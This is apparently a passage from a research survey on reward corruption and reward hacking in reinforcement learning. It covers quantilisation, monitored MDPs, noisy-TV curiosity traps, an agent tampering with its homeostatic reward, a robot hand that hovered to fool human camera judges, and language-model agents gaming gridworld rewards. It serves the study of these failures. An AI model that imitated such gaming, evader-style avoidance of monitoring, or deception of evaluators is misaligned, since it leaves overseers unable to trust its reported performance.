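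Suppose there are six risky rooms with readings of 1/6, 2/6 and so on up to 1, and at most two of the readings are false. After exploring, the second agent settles in the room that reads 1. In another possible world, the readings are the same, but that room is worth 1/6 and the room that reads 1/6 is worth 1. Only two readings are false in that world, and good rooms are as common as before. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it stays where it is and earns 1/6 per step when it could have earned 1. With 100 rooms, the regret would be 0.99.

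If the agent distrusts perfect scores and prefers the room with a reading of 5/6, the same construction applies to that room. The safe rooms don't help either, because in the theorem's example they all have the lowest reward and the agent learns nothing in them about other rooms.

This result concerns the worst case. The second agent does as well as possible on average over the worlds it considers likely, so the designer could discount the result if somebody can write a sensible prior that makes the unlucky world very improbable. But it would be rash to assume that the unlucky world is improbable, because in the shower and the boat race, the false reading itself attracts the agent to the state where it occurs.

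The result is consistent with the earlier argument that an agent can't expect to raise a correct belief by spoiling its sensor. The second agent has no incentive to short-circuit anything, but it can still end up in the shower by mistake.

### Letting one state report on another

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state's reward only while it is in that state. If a robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower, the robot has no other reading to check the false one against. A language model that grades its own answers similarly has no independent check on its grades. Everitt and colleagues call feedback decoupled if the agent can also learn about one state's reward while it is in another. In their model, the agent receives a report on a randomly chosen state at each step, although the report may be blank.

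In one example, two states are each worth either 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one of them produces corrupt reports.

| Feedback | Reports received in state 1 | Reports received in state 2 | Possible intended rewards (state 1, state 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | state 1 is worth 0 | state 2 is worth 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | state 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | state 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | (0, 1) |

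With decoupled feedback, any other answer would mean that the reports from both states were corrupt, which the agent knows is impossible. Ordinary feedback lets the agent rule out only (1, 0).

The general theorem assumes that at most q states corrupt reports, that the agent can travel between any two states, and that it can receive reports on every state either from a safe state or from more than 2q different states. Under these conditions, some policy learns the whole intended reward function in finite expected time. The agent can trust any report it receives in a safe state. If no safe state provides reports on a given state, the agent can take a majority vote, since at most q of the reports are wrong. A second theorem shows that under the same conditions, the average regret of the agent that treats readings as evidence falls to zero in the long run.

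The long run may be very long. The proof has the agent wander at random, and bounds the expected learning time by

$$4D\,|A|^{2D}\,|S|^3,$$

where D is the longest expected journey between two states by the quickest route. With 25 states, four actions and a D of 5, this comes to about 330 billion steps. An agent that explored more sensibly would need far fewer.

Everitt and colleagues use the theorem to compare several ways of teaching an agent what people value. One method uses stories, which can describe almost any situation and which the agent can hear almost anywhere, so it should get enough reports for a majority vote. In another, a person carefully evaluates selected situations, including past ones, and the agent can receive these evaluations back in the laboratory.

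A third method, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, does less well. The agent infers the intended reward by watching a person who knows it. But the person's choices mostly give information about states a few steps away, so the agent can learn about any one state from only a few places. Some safety researchers had argued that such agents are immune to corruption because they use their observations only as evidence.

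Everitt and colleagues answer with a two-state example. Whenever the agent is in the second state, it sees the person choose the action that favours staying there. Either the person likes that state, or the agent misperceives the person's actions while it is there. The agent can't learn which explanation is true from the first state. If it considers misperception less likely, it stays in the second state permanently, even if the person wanted the opposite. They add that this example is more contrived than the shower example, so these agents may be less vulnerable than ordinary ones.

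The majority vote works only if the error depends on where the agent is when it receives a report, not on which state the report describes. This is reasonable for a faulty sensor, but much less so for human error. If people overrate an outcome, they will do so wherever the agent asks them, and the majority will be wrong. Everitt and colleagues note that irrational behaviour and mistaken evaluations probably need different assumptions.

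The theorems also require a corruption function that stays the same and an agent that always knows which state it is in. They do not cover cases where the state is hidden or where the agent can change the corruption itself, for example by building a delusion box.

### Choosing at random among good options

An agent that receives only ordinary feedback can still protect itself by not always choosing the highest reading. Jessica Taylor proposed this approach, called quantilisation, in 2016. In the simplest version, the agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one of them at random and stays there.

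Suppose that good states are common, as in the fourth assumption, and that at most q of all |S| states are corrupt. The list then contains at least (1 − δ)|S| states. At worst, q of these are worth nothing and the rest are worth δ, so the average regret per step is at most

$$1 - \delta\left(1 - \frac{q}{(1-\delta)|S|}\right).$$

With a higher threshold, the uncorrupted states on the list have higher rewards, but the list is shorter, so the agent is more likely to pick a corrupt state. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), which limits the regret to 1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))². With one corrupt state among 1,000, the threshold is about 0.97, the list has at least 32 states, and the regret is at most about 0.06. Under the same assumptions, the two idealised agents can have a regret close to 1.

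Choosing at random helps here because the corrupt states tend to be the ones a maximiser would choose. If states were corrupted at random, choosing at random would not help.

The agent also has to randomise over states rather than actions. Suppose one action leads to a state with an accurate reward reading and a true value of almost 1, and 99 actions lead to a corrupt state that reads 1 but is worth 0. Many standard algorithms add some randomness to their choice of action, and would spend nearly all their time in the corrupt state. A quantiliser that chooses at random between the two states ends up in the accurate one half the time.

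Everitt and colleagues tested the idea on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and an intended reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles gave a reward of 0.9, and the other tiles gave 0.1. They compared the quantiliser with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, and with a more random version called softmax Q-learning. Each agent had 100 runs of a million steps.

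| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax Q-learning | Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.074 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.111 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 |

The table gives the average intended reward per step. Q-learning had an average observed reward of about 0.92 in all three settings, so it appeared to do very well while it stayed on the corrupt tile. The quantiliser did much better on average, but its results varied widely between runs because a run that picked the corrupt tile earned almost no intended reward.

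The results with one goal tile are odd because all three thresholds leave the same two tiles on the list, so an even choice between them should give about 0.45 whatever the threshold. The agent in the experiment presumably differed from the one in the theorem. The grid doesn't meet the theorem's conditions either, because most of its tiles are worth only 0.1.

In most tasks, an agent can't earn a high reward by staying in one place. Everitt and colleagues therefore define a general quantiliser that chooses among policies that get their reward from different states. They prove a similar but often much weaker bound for it, and say it is impractical because it must evaluate every stationary policy. They are more hopeful about the boat race, where circling scored only about 20% more than a winning strategy. A quantiliser that gave up about 20% of the observed reward could choose from many ways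 of winning.

### Errors that average out

The false reading at the shower is hard to detect because it is wrong in the same way every time, so the robot learns nothing by going back. Random noise, by contrast, varies from one reading to the next. Timor and colleagues analyse its effect on REINFORCE, a basic training algorithm that runs a number of episodes and then adjusts the policy along the policy gradient, the direction that seems to raise reward.

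They assume that each observed reward equals the true one plus an error. The errors are independent of one another and of what the agent has done so far, and they have a mean of zero and a variance of σ². The estimated gradient ĝ is then right on average, and its variance satisfies

$$\text{Var}[\hat g] \le \text{Var}[\hat g]_{\text{no noise}} + \frac{\sigma^2 H W^2}{K(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here H is the number of steps in an episode, K is the number of episodes, γ is the discount factor, and W² measures how strongly a single action can affect the policy's parameters. The noise makes each adjustment less precise, but doubling the number of episodes halves the bound on the extra variance.

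A designer with a fixed budget can choose between a few accurate rewards and many noisy ones. Timor and colleagues show that the bound on the extra variance is proportional to the price of one episode's rewards multiplied by their noise variance. Buying more accurate rewards is therefore better if doubling the price cuts the noise variance by more than half, and buying more episodes is better if it cuts it by less than half.

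This reasoning fails when the error depends systematically on the state or action. Training then follows the gradient of the intended reward plus the gradient of the policy's expected total error. More episodes make the estimate of this sum more precise, but they don't remove the error's gradient. An error that is the same everywhere does no harm, since no change of behaviour affects it. The shower's error occurs only in the shower, so it pushes the policy towards the shower.

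*Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) considers a case in between. At each step, the agent gets an uncorrupted reading with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise an adversary chooses any number, however large. A single enormous number can ruin an average. But if ε is well below one half, an agent that returns to a state many times gets mostly uncorrupted readings there, so it can use a statistic that ignores outliers, such as the median. If the shower short-circuited the sensor only one time in ten, the robot could find this out by staying there and taking repeated readings.

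### Rewards that count even when nobody sees them

Sometimes an agent gets no reward reading. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, describe a household robot that gets its rewards from its owner and from sensors around the home. If it spills water while the owner is out, it receives no penalty, but the spill is just as bad as if the owner were home. They want the robot to understand that a missing reward doesn't make all behaviour equally good, and that it gains nothing by avoiding supervision or breaking the sensors.

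The model has two linked parts, an environment and a monitor. The environment works as usual and produces an intended reward at every step. The monitor is a second process, with its own states and actions, that determines whether the agent sees that reward. Its state might include whether the owner is home or how much battery a sensor has left, and its actions might include asking for feedback. The agent aims to maximise the intended reward, seen or unseen, plus any reward or penalty from the monitor.

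The monitor therefore affects what the agent knows but not how well it is doing. In this respect the model resembles a POMDP.

Most results for these processes assume a truthful monitor, which shows either the intended reward or nothing. An agent can handle missing rewards much more easily than false ones, because it knows which readings it lacks.

Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, illustrate the model with a corridor that has a small coin at the left end and a large one at the right. The agent starts next to the small coin. A button switches monitoring on, and each step with monitoring on subtracts 1 from the agent's reward. With monitoring off, the agent still earns the value of any coin it collects, but it doesn't see the reward. If the agent gives enough weight to future rewards, the best policy is to walk to the large coin and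 leave monitoring off.

The agent can't learn this without switching monitoring on at some point, and a common exploration method never does so. Optimistic agents assume that anything they haven't tried is very rewarding, try it, and lower their estimate if the reward is smaller than expected. In the corridor, an optimistic agent collects the small coin but gets no reward reading, so its estimate stays high. Both coins continue to look equally good, the small one is closer, and pressing the button seems to have only a downside, so the agent keeps collecting the small coin forever.

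Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling handle missing rewards by separating exploration from reward. Their agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state. When the lowest count is too small for the time that has passed, the agent goes to that state and tries that action, however bad it looks. Otherwise, it takes the action that seems best. They prove that its behaviour converges to the best policy if the monitor is truthful, every state is reachable from every other, and there is some way to observe every reward.

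In the experiments, optimism worked best when the environment was predictable and the agent saw every reward. It failed even when a monitor hid positive and negative rewards at random half the time. Only the new method found the best policy in the great majority of runs with every monitor tested, including one that revealed rewards only after the right sequence of penalized actions.

### Rewards that the agent can never see

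If the agent can never observe some of the rewards, it may be unable to tell apart two worlds that require different behaviour. A monitored process is unsolvable if no policy is best in all the worlds that fit what the agent can observe. It is hopeless if every policy is best in at least one of those worlds, as happens when the agent never sees any reward. The hopeless case resembles the no-free-lunch theorem, since the agent's readings give it no reason to prefer one policy over another.

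Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, assume the worst about rewards the agent can never see. In their example, an agent can go up to gold bars, right to a snake, or left to either a snake or a more valuable treasure chest. It can never learn what is on the left, so it assumes a snake is there and takes the gold, even if the treasure is there instead. They call the best policy under this assumption minimax-optimal.

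An agent that assumes the worst about every reward it hasn't seen won't try to observe those rewards. The algorithm therefore alternates between episodes in which the agent earns as much as it can under this assumption and episodes in which it tries to observe rewards it has never seen. The second kind becomes rarer over time, so the agent gradually stops looking for rewards that may never appear.

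They also give the first bound on how long learning takes in such a process. With high probability, the number of steps on which the agent does noticeably worse than the minimax-optimal policy is at most proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the lowest nonzero chance of seeing any reward. If ρ falls from 1 to 0.05, the bound becomes about 20 times larger. They prove for a simpler problem that this dependence on ρ is essentially unavoidable.

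The new algorithm did better than the earlier method of Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling on 43 of 48 test problems and about as well on the other five. In a separate grid, some cells carried a penalty of 10 that the agent could never see. The new algorithm learned to avoid these cells, even when the monitor revealed the other rewards only 5% of the time, while the earlier method kept visiting them. The new algorithm needed 30% fewer steps on average when it started with a description of how the monitor worked.

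The grid favored a pessimistic agent because the hidden penalty was the lowest possible reward. If those cells had held a large reward instead, the same caution would have made the agent miss a good deal of it. Kazemipour and colleagues also note that the earlier method would eventually reach the minimax-optimal policy if it started with pessimistic estimates, so the comparison partly reflects their choice of starting estimates.

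### Guessing the rewards that are missing

People expect a plant to need water whichever room it is in, and they rarely assume the worst about an unwatched room. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025) tested whether a neural network could generalize in the same way. Their simulated robot waters plants on a 10-by-10 grid. It earns a reward of 1 for watering a plant that needs it, and loses 1 for overwatering and 0.2 for spilling water on the floor.

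In the first test, the robot could check its reward at any step for a penalty of 0.2. Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained a network to predict rewards, using the ones the robot had seen, and replaced all rewards with the network's predictions when training the robot. The robot soon stopped checking its reward and continued to water the plants properly. When they counted missing rewards as zero instead, the robot checked at every step. Watering a plant then counted for nothing unless the robot saw the reward, so it had in effect learned to maximise visible reward. When they ignored steps with missing rewards, the robot checked whenever it watered a plant.

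Next they let the robot see its rewards only in the left half of the room. This makes the problem formally unsolvable, since nothing the robot observes rules out that watering plants on the right is harmful. The network generalized from plants on the left to plants on the right, and the robot earned nearly the same reward in both halves.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling then put cacti in the right half, where watering one carried a penalty of 1 that the robot could not see. The robot's input marked cacti differently from other plants, but it watered them about as often as the others. Its success in the half-room had depended on the world being as regular as its network assumed. They call this failure overgeneralisation and define it formally in the journal version of the paper (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026).

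Their remedy, like most versions of Dream-MPC, relies on disagreement between networks. They train 500 reward models from different random starting points. At each update, they draw ten at random and improve the policy using the one that predicts the least reward. In the final test, the robot saw its rewards for both ordinary plants and cacti on the left and encountered several new kinds of plant on the right.

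With a single reward model, the robot watered one new kind about 4.0 times per episode and the ordinary plants on that side 4.1 times. With the cautious method, it watered the new kind about a fifth as often and the ordinary plants 16% more often. A milder version, which averaged the worst five of the ten models, had almost the same effect.

The cautious robot still doesn't know whether the new plants need water. It holds back only because its models disagree about them.

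## Agents that reward themselves from an internal signal

In many tasks the reward is so rare that an agent has almost nothing to learn from. If it gets no reward until it leaves a maze, it can't tell which of its early moves were good. Designers therefore often add a second reward that the agent computes from its own internal variables, such as how badly it predicted the last observation. The observed reward is then the task reward plus some multiple of the internal one, while the intended reward still depends only on the task.

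### Curiosity and the noisy TV

The best-known internal reward is curiosity, which pays an agent for its prediction errors. As the agent becomes familiar with a place, its predictions improve and the reward there shrinks, so it has a reason to move on. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on this reward alone in 54 environments, most of them video games. One version scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games, although the score was never used as a reward.

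Some of these successes had odd causes. One agent learned to bowl better than agents trained on the score itself. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* suggests that the agent pursued strikes because the scoreboard's flashing after each one was hard to predict.

Burda and colleagues also tested a well-known thought experiment. They put an agent in a maze of nine rooms, as far as possible from a goal that gave a reward of 1. Agents trained on the goal reward alone never found the goal, while agents that also had a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television that the agent could switch to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently after much longer training.

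The television keeps producing reward because the agent can never learn to predict it. Suppose the reward for an observation is its surprisal, −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the agent's model gave to that observation. In a corridor that always looks the same, a perfect model gives the next observation a probability of 1, so the reward falls to 0. If the television has 32 equally likely channels, even a perfect model gives each a probability of 1/32, so every change of channel earns log₂ 32 = 5 bits, however long the agent has been watching.

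This can happen even if the world isn't random. If the channels followed a fixed order that depended on something the agent couldn't see, they would be just as unpredictable to the agent. Burda and colleagues list partial observability as a cause of the same problem, along with poor learning algorithms and overly simple models.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) works out which policies are best under the reward and shows that the problem is the reward itself. In the paper's example, a machine has an alarm that will either ring once after an unknown delay or never ring. The agent must commit permanently to one of two modes, inspection or play. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then leaves a display switched off. Play reveals nothing about the alarm but keeps the display showing random colours.

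If the agent gives the alarm a 50% chance of ringing, the first observation has an expected surprisal of 2 bits in either mode. After that, the agent earns another bit from the display at every second step in play mode and nothing in inspection mode. The best policy therefore always skips inspection, however much weight the agent gives to the future. The older knowledge-seeking agents that stopped to watch a noisy tile had the same fault.

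### Rewarding only what can be learned

One early remedy was to compute prediction errors only on features that help identify the agent's last action, which was meant to filter out noise the agent couldn't control. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) explains that this fails when the agent has the TV's remote control, because its actions then affect the noise.

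*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) proposes another remedy, in which the agent instead predicts what a fixed, randomly initialised network will output for the observation it has just made. The same observation always produces the same output, and OpenAI described the method as immune to the noisy TV.

In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) tested both curiosity and this method on a grid of 900 cells. Each cell in one half always shows the same pattern of 200 pixels, while each cell in the other half shows a new random pattern on every visit. The agent's world model should learn the fixed half, where it can make progress.

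| How the agent explores | Model's final error on the fixed half |
|---|---|
| Reward for prediction error | 7.1 |
| Random-network method, given the pixels | 6.8 |
| Random movement | 2.3 |
| Random-network method, given only the cell's position | 2.2 |
| Reward for prediction error above the estimated noise level | 1.9 |

The agent with the plain curiosity reward stopped visiting the fixed half within a few thousand steps. The random-network method did almost as badly when its input included the pixels, presumably because every random pattern is an input the predictor hasn't been trained on. Bhaskara and Wang's own method, in the last row, trains a second network to estimate how much error will remain once the model has learned all it can, and rewards only the error above that estimate.

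A related approach rewards recent improvement in the agent's predictions. Hou, An and Du (2025) tested it in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* on a task in which a car has to explore a valley. They added an action that freezes the car and returns random numbers as observations. With this action available, the share of the valley's states visited by the agent with the action-based features fell from 91% to 13%, while the share visited by the agent rewarded for improvement fell only from 77% to 67%. Without the noise, four of the six other methods visited more states than the agent rewarded for improvement.

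### Needs that the agent can reset

A designer could also limit how much internal reward the agent can ever collect, for example by basing the reward on needs. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed such a reward as a model of animal behaviour. They define an animal's drive as the distance between its internal state, such as its glucose level and temperature, and an ideal set point. The reward for an event is how much it reduces the drive. Food is therefore rewarding to a hungry animal, but as *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, the same food has a negative reward for an animal that has already eaten enough.

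In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested whether the limit protects such a reward from tampering. In the first of two grid tasks, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. It sees only the 7-by-7 area in front of it. It earns a task reward of 1 − 0.9t/640 if it reaches the goal at step t, and none otherwise.

The agent also has three needs, each between 0 and 1. They start at 0.5 and grow by a fixed amount at every step, 1/160 or 1/40 in the main experiments. A view that the agent hasn't yet seen in that episode lowers the first need by 0.1. Picking up an object brings the second need down to 0, and opening or closing a door does the same for the third. The drive is the sum of the squared needs, and the internal reward is the reduction in drive:

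$$D(h) = h_1^2 + h_2^2 + h_3^2, \qquad r_t = D(h_t) - D(h_{t+1}).$$

At the start, picking up the key therefore earns about 0.5² = 0.25, which guides the agent towards the goal.

Metoyer then gave the agent a way to tamper. The game has a seventh action that normally does nothing, but in some runs that action reset all three needs to 0. At the start of an episode the drive is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, so the first use of this action earns 0.75.

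### Why the total is capped

Pressing again immediately earns nothing, because the needs are already 0. If the agent waits 100 steps at the slower growth rate, and nothing else relieves its needs, each need grows to 0.625 and the next press earns 3 × 0.625² ≈ 1.17. But the agent has lost the same amount while waiting, because every increase in drive counts as a negative reward.

The same cancellation happens in any episode. When we add up the rewards over T steps, every drive except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

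$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(D(h_t)-D(h_{t+1})\big) = D(h_0) - D(h_T) \le D(h_0) = 0.75.$$

The inequality holds because a sum of squares can't be negative. With a discount factor γ below 1, the terms no longer cancel completely, but what remains can only lower the total:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t = D(h_0) - \sum_{k=1}^{T-1}\big(\gamma^{k-1}-\gamma^{k}\big)\,D(h_k) - \gamma^{T-1}D(h_T) \le 0.75.$$

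Each bracket is positive because γ is below 1. A press sets one of these drives to 0, which is an ordinary value, so the proof covers tampering too.

An agent that never reaches the goal therefore earns at most 0.75 in an episode. In a typical layout, the shortest route to the goal takes 17 steps. An agent that presses once and then takes that route earns 1 − 0.9 × 18/640 ≈ 0.97 for the task, plus nearly all of the 0.75.

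Metoyer checked this on 200 layouts of each task, with γ = 0.99. In the settings that included the reset action, the best route found that solved the task had a discounted total of at least 1.46 on every layout. That route included one or two presses, so the best policy tampers but also solves the task.

### What the agents learned

Metoyer trained the agents with PPO, a standard algorithm that adjusts a policy directly, as A2C does. Each run lasted two million steps, and some used a common option that rescales the learning signal within each small batch of experience. A run counted as solved if the agent reached the goal in an average of at least 90% of episodes near the end of training.

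| Task | Growth of needs per step | Rescaling | Solved with reset action | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door | 1/160 | on | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Key and door | 1/160 | off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Key and door | 1/40 | on | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Key and door | 1/40 | off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Key, door and ball | 1/160 | on | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

In total, the agents solved the first task in 2 of 80 runs with the reset action and 71 of 80 without it. They solved the second task, which requires fetching a ball from behind a locked door, in 0 of 20 runs with the reset action and 20 of 20 without it.

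With rescaling on, the resettable signal was also worse than no internal signal. Agents trained on the task reward alone solved the first task in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the needs raised this to 20 of 20 at the slower growth rate, and then adding the reset action lowered it to 1 of 20. With rescaling off, agents trained on the task reward alone never solved the task, so the comparison isn't possible.

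A tenth of the way through training, the median agent with rescaling on and the faster growth rate pressed the button on 71% of steps. By the end of training, the agents' choices were close to random in nearly every run. They pressed the button on 6% to 10% of steps at the slower growth rate and 19% to 27% at the faster rate, compared with 14% for an agent that chooses among seven actions at random. They usually picked up the key but opened the door in only about one episode in six.

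### An incentive to tamper or a failure to learn

For the reward-seeker with a delusion box, tampering was the best policy, so a better planner would have tampered more reliably. Metoyer's agents had no such incentive to give up the task. When Metoyer replayed their policies on the 200 layouts, the discounted total of the reward they were trained on was about 0.7, less than half of what the best solving routes earned.

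Metoyer calls this result wireheading, but it doesn't fit the formal definition of reward hacking. Switching from a policy that solves the task to one of these near-random policies lowers both the observed and the intended reward.

An agent with the reset action could have earned as much as the agents without it by behaving in the same way and never using it. At the slower growth rate, the agents without the reset action typically solved the task in about 20 steps. The discounted task reward for that is about 0.80, and their needs brought in more. They managed this while seeing only part of the grid, as the agents with the reset action did. Metoyer's check gave the solver a full view, and perhaps no policy with a limited view could do as well as that solver, but the comparison between the two groups of agents doesn't depend on a full view.

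The reason the learning failed is less clear. Metoyer suggests that near-random behaviour already collects almost all the available internal reward. Metoyer didn't measure a random policy, but the formula for the discounted total gives a lower bound on the internal reward it would collect. An agent choosing actions at random presses once every seven steps on average. Even if nothing else relieves its needs, its expected internal total at the slower growth rate is about 0.69, or 92% of the cap.

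The presses also remove the guidance that the needs were meant to give. Seven steps after a press, at the slower growth rate, the need to pick something up has grown to only 0.04, so picking up the key earns about 0.002 instead of 0.25. This would explain why the signal stops helping, but not why agents do worse with it than without it. To explain that, Metoyer proposes that the frequent small rewards for pressing drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal when the algorithm rescales each batch, but the experiments don't test this. The agents did have the chance to learn, since they reached the goal at least once in 79 of the 80 runs on the first task.

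Agents reliably solved the task again when each press carried a large enough penalty. With rescaling on and the slower growth rate, they solved the first task in 1 of 20 runs with no penalty, 3 of 20 with a penalty of 0.01, and all 20 with a penalty of 0.1. A random policy presses about 91 times in a full episode, so a penalty of 0.1 loses it about 9 points per episode, far more than the 0.75 it could gain. A penalty of 0.01 loses it only about 0.9. This fix requires the designer to detect the tampering and penalize it, which is often the hard part.

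Agents without the reset action sometimes failed in a similar way. When needs grew by 1/20 per step, agents in nine of ten runs ended up repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up again. Each pick-up relieved one need, but the other two stayed near their maximum. In Metoyer's replays of these policies, the average discounted total was −0.94, while the best routes that solved the task earned at least 0.97.

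An agent can also fail at the key-and-door game because its reward encourages the wrong behaviour. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) analyses an exploration bonus in a version of the same game. If the bonus is large enough and the agent values the future enough, the best policy is to delay reaching the goal to collect more of the bonus. A better learning algorithm might be enough with Metoyer's reward, but here it would make the agent procrastinate more reliably, so the designer has to change the reward.

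### How much a small study can show

Metoyer wrote predictions before each of the last three rounds of training and recorded a digital fingerprint of each file. Readers can check that the files haven't changed since, but they have to take Metoyer's word for when the predictions were written. Nine of the 23 hypotheses failed. For example, Metoyer wrongly predicted that the habit of dropping and re-grabbing the key would appear in the second task, and that agents would keep pressing and mostly fail at a penalty of 0.1.

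The failed predictions make the successful ones more credible, since Metoyer didn't report only what worked. They also suggest that Metoyer's understanding of these agents was limited, which is a reason to be cautious about the explanation of the failure. The comparison between the cap and the solving routes came after all the experiments, but the timing matters less because the comparison rests on a proof and a direct calculation.

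The gap between 2 of 80 and 71 of 80 is far too large to be chance, but it is less clear how far the result generalises. Metoyer used one algorithm with essentially one configuration, in two small grid worlds where a reset action was always within reach. The most important untested setting is how strongly PPO favours varied behaviour. The failing agents ended up close to random, so a different value might cure the problem. The result is a counterexample to the general claim that a capped reward is safe from a learner whenever the best policy does the task, but it gives little idea of how often capped rewards fail.

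Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, found a partly similar failure in larger models. They trained language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on text versions of Leike and colleagues' gridworlds. Training raised the observed reward but didn't improve the hidden performance score, and sometimes lowered it. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to poor exploration, because the models were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy early and settled on it before trying a safer one. Metoyer's agents had the opposite problem and ended training without settling on a strategy. Metoyer also points out that the unsafe strategy earns more observed reward than the safe one in one of the language-model tasks, so the incentive there is also wrong.

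Çağatan and Zhao found a closer match when they tested models they had not trained on the tasks. In a small boat-racing grid, GPT-5-mini got stuck stepping on and off a single reward tile and averaged an observed reward of 9.4. Qwen3-235B-Thinking went round the track as intended and averaged 24.1.

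## Robots judged by a camera

In a key-and-door game, the program registers exactly when the agent reaches the goal. When a robot picks up a cup, someone or something has to judge whether it succeeded, usually through a camera, and can be fooled. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects by having people judge videos of its attempts. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the hand learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

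*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the training method. A person watches two clips, each lasting one or two seconds, and picks the better one. A neural network called a reward model learns to predict these choices, and the policy learns to maximise the predicted reward. The reward model uses the same formula as RENEW, with each clip's total predicted reward in place of the logarithm of an event's probability.

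### Why the hand hovered

Simple geometry is enough to explain this case, without the theory of human judgement from partial views. A point at a distance X from the camera's axis and Z in front of the camera appears in the image at a position proportional to X/Z. Doubling both distances leaves the image unchanged, so a single image doesn't determine how far away anything is. Suppose a ball is 100 cm from the camera and a hand 10 cm wide hovers 10 cm in front of the ball. The hand looks as wide in the image as an 11 cm hand at the ball would. It also hides part of the ball, as a grasping hand does. Someone watching a two-second clip could easily miss the difference.

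Suppose people prefer a real grasp to aimless waving nine times out of ten. The reward model then learns a reward difference of ln 9, or about 2.2, between the two. If hovering looks just like grasping, people prefer it to waving just as often, so the model gives it the same reward. Hovering takes much less skill, so the policy will probably find it first, and training reinforces it. This can happen even if the policy doesn't represent the camera or the person watching, let alone intend to deceive anyone.

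Christiano and colleagues allow for a 10% chance that a person answers at random. This corrects only for noise, and the error here is the same every time. They also found that collecting new comparisons during training keeps the policy from exploiting flaws in the reward model. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) likewise recommends further feedback against such exploits, but it lists the robot hand as a case where the human feedback was wrong. A reward model could have predicted those judgements perfectly and still rewarded the hand for hovering, and more comparisons from the same camera would have repeated the mistake.

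The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. Dharna and colleagues attribute the failure to the single viewpoint. A camera at the side would have shown the gap between the hand and the object.

A second view helps only if the judge uses it properly. *World Action Agent* (2026) describes a robot controlled by a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text as input and outputs text. Before closing its gripper on a pudding box, the model judged that both fingers were aligned with the sides of the box. The side view showed that they weren't, and the gripper closed on nothing. The model recognised the empty grasp in its next observation. In another attempt, it released a bowl near the edge of a plate and continued to describe the bowl as centred.

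### Models that watch the video

Human judgements are expensive, so robotics researchers increasingly use vision-language models to produce the reward. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 of these models on 2,831 examples of real robot attempts. Each model scored the attempts from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion).

Lee and colleagues illustrate the errors with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics:

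- A robot told to pull out a drawer missed the handle and left the drawer closed. The model scored the attempt 5.
- On another attempt, the robot opened the drawer. The model scored it 2.
- A robot told to put a toy monkey on a towel ended up holding it above the towel. The model scored this 5.

When asked to describe the first video, the model correctly identified the objects but added that the gripper closed around the handle and pulled. Lee and colleagues suggest that it had partial evidence of the action and filled in the rest with what usually happens. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, a later version detects success from raw video instead of snapshots, to catch failures partway through an attempt. But video may not be enough to prevent these errors, since the older model made them when given video.

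Another common error is to count an attempt as a success because the robot arm ends up in the right place, even though it hasn't done the task. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) tested a model on images in which the arm's pose closely matched a successful attempt at opening a faucet. In half of the images, the arm hadn't touched the faucet. Accuracy rose substantially when the model also received the first and last frames of an expert's attempt.

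Lee and colleagues trained their own model, RoboReward-8B, partly on videos of robots succeeding at a task, paired with instructions the robots had not carried out. RoboReward-8B had the lowest average error of the 22 models, at 0.665 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.906 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. They then used both models and a human judge to train a real robot arm.

| Source of reward | Success at moving the monkey | Success at opening the drawer |
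|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
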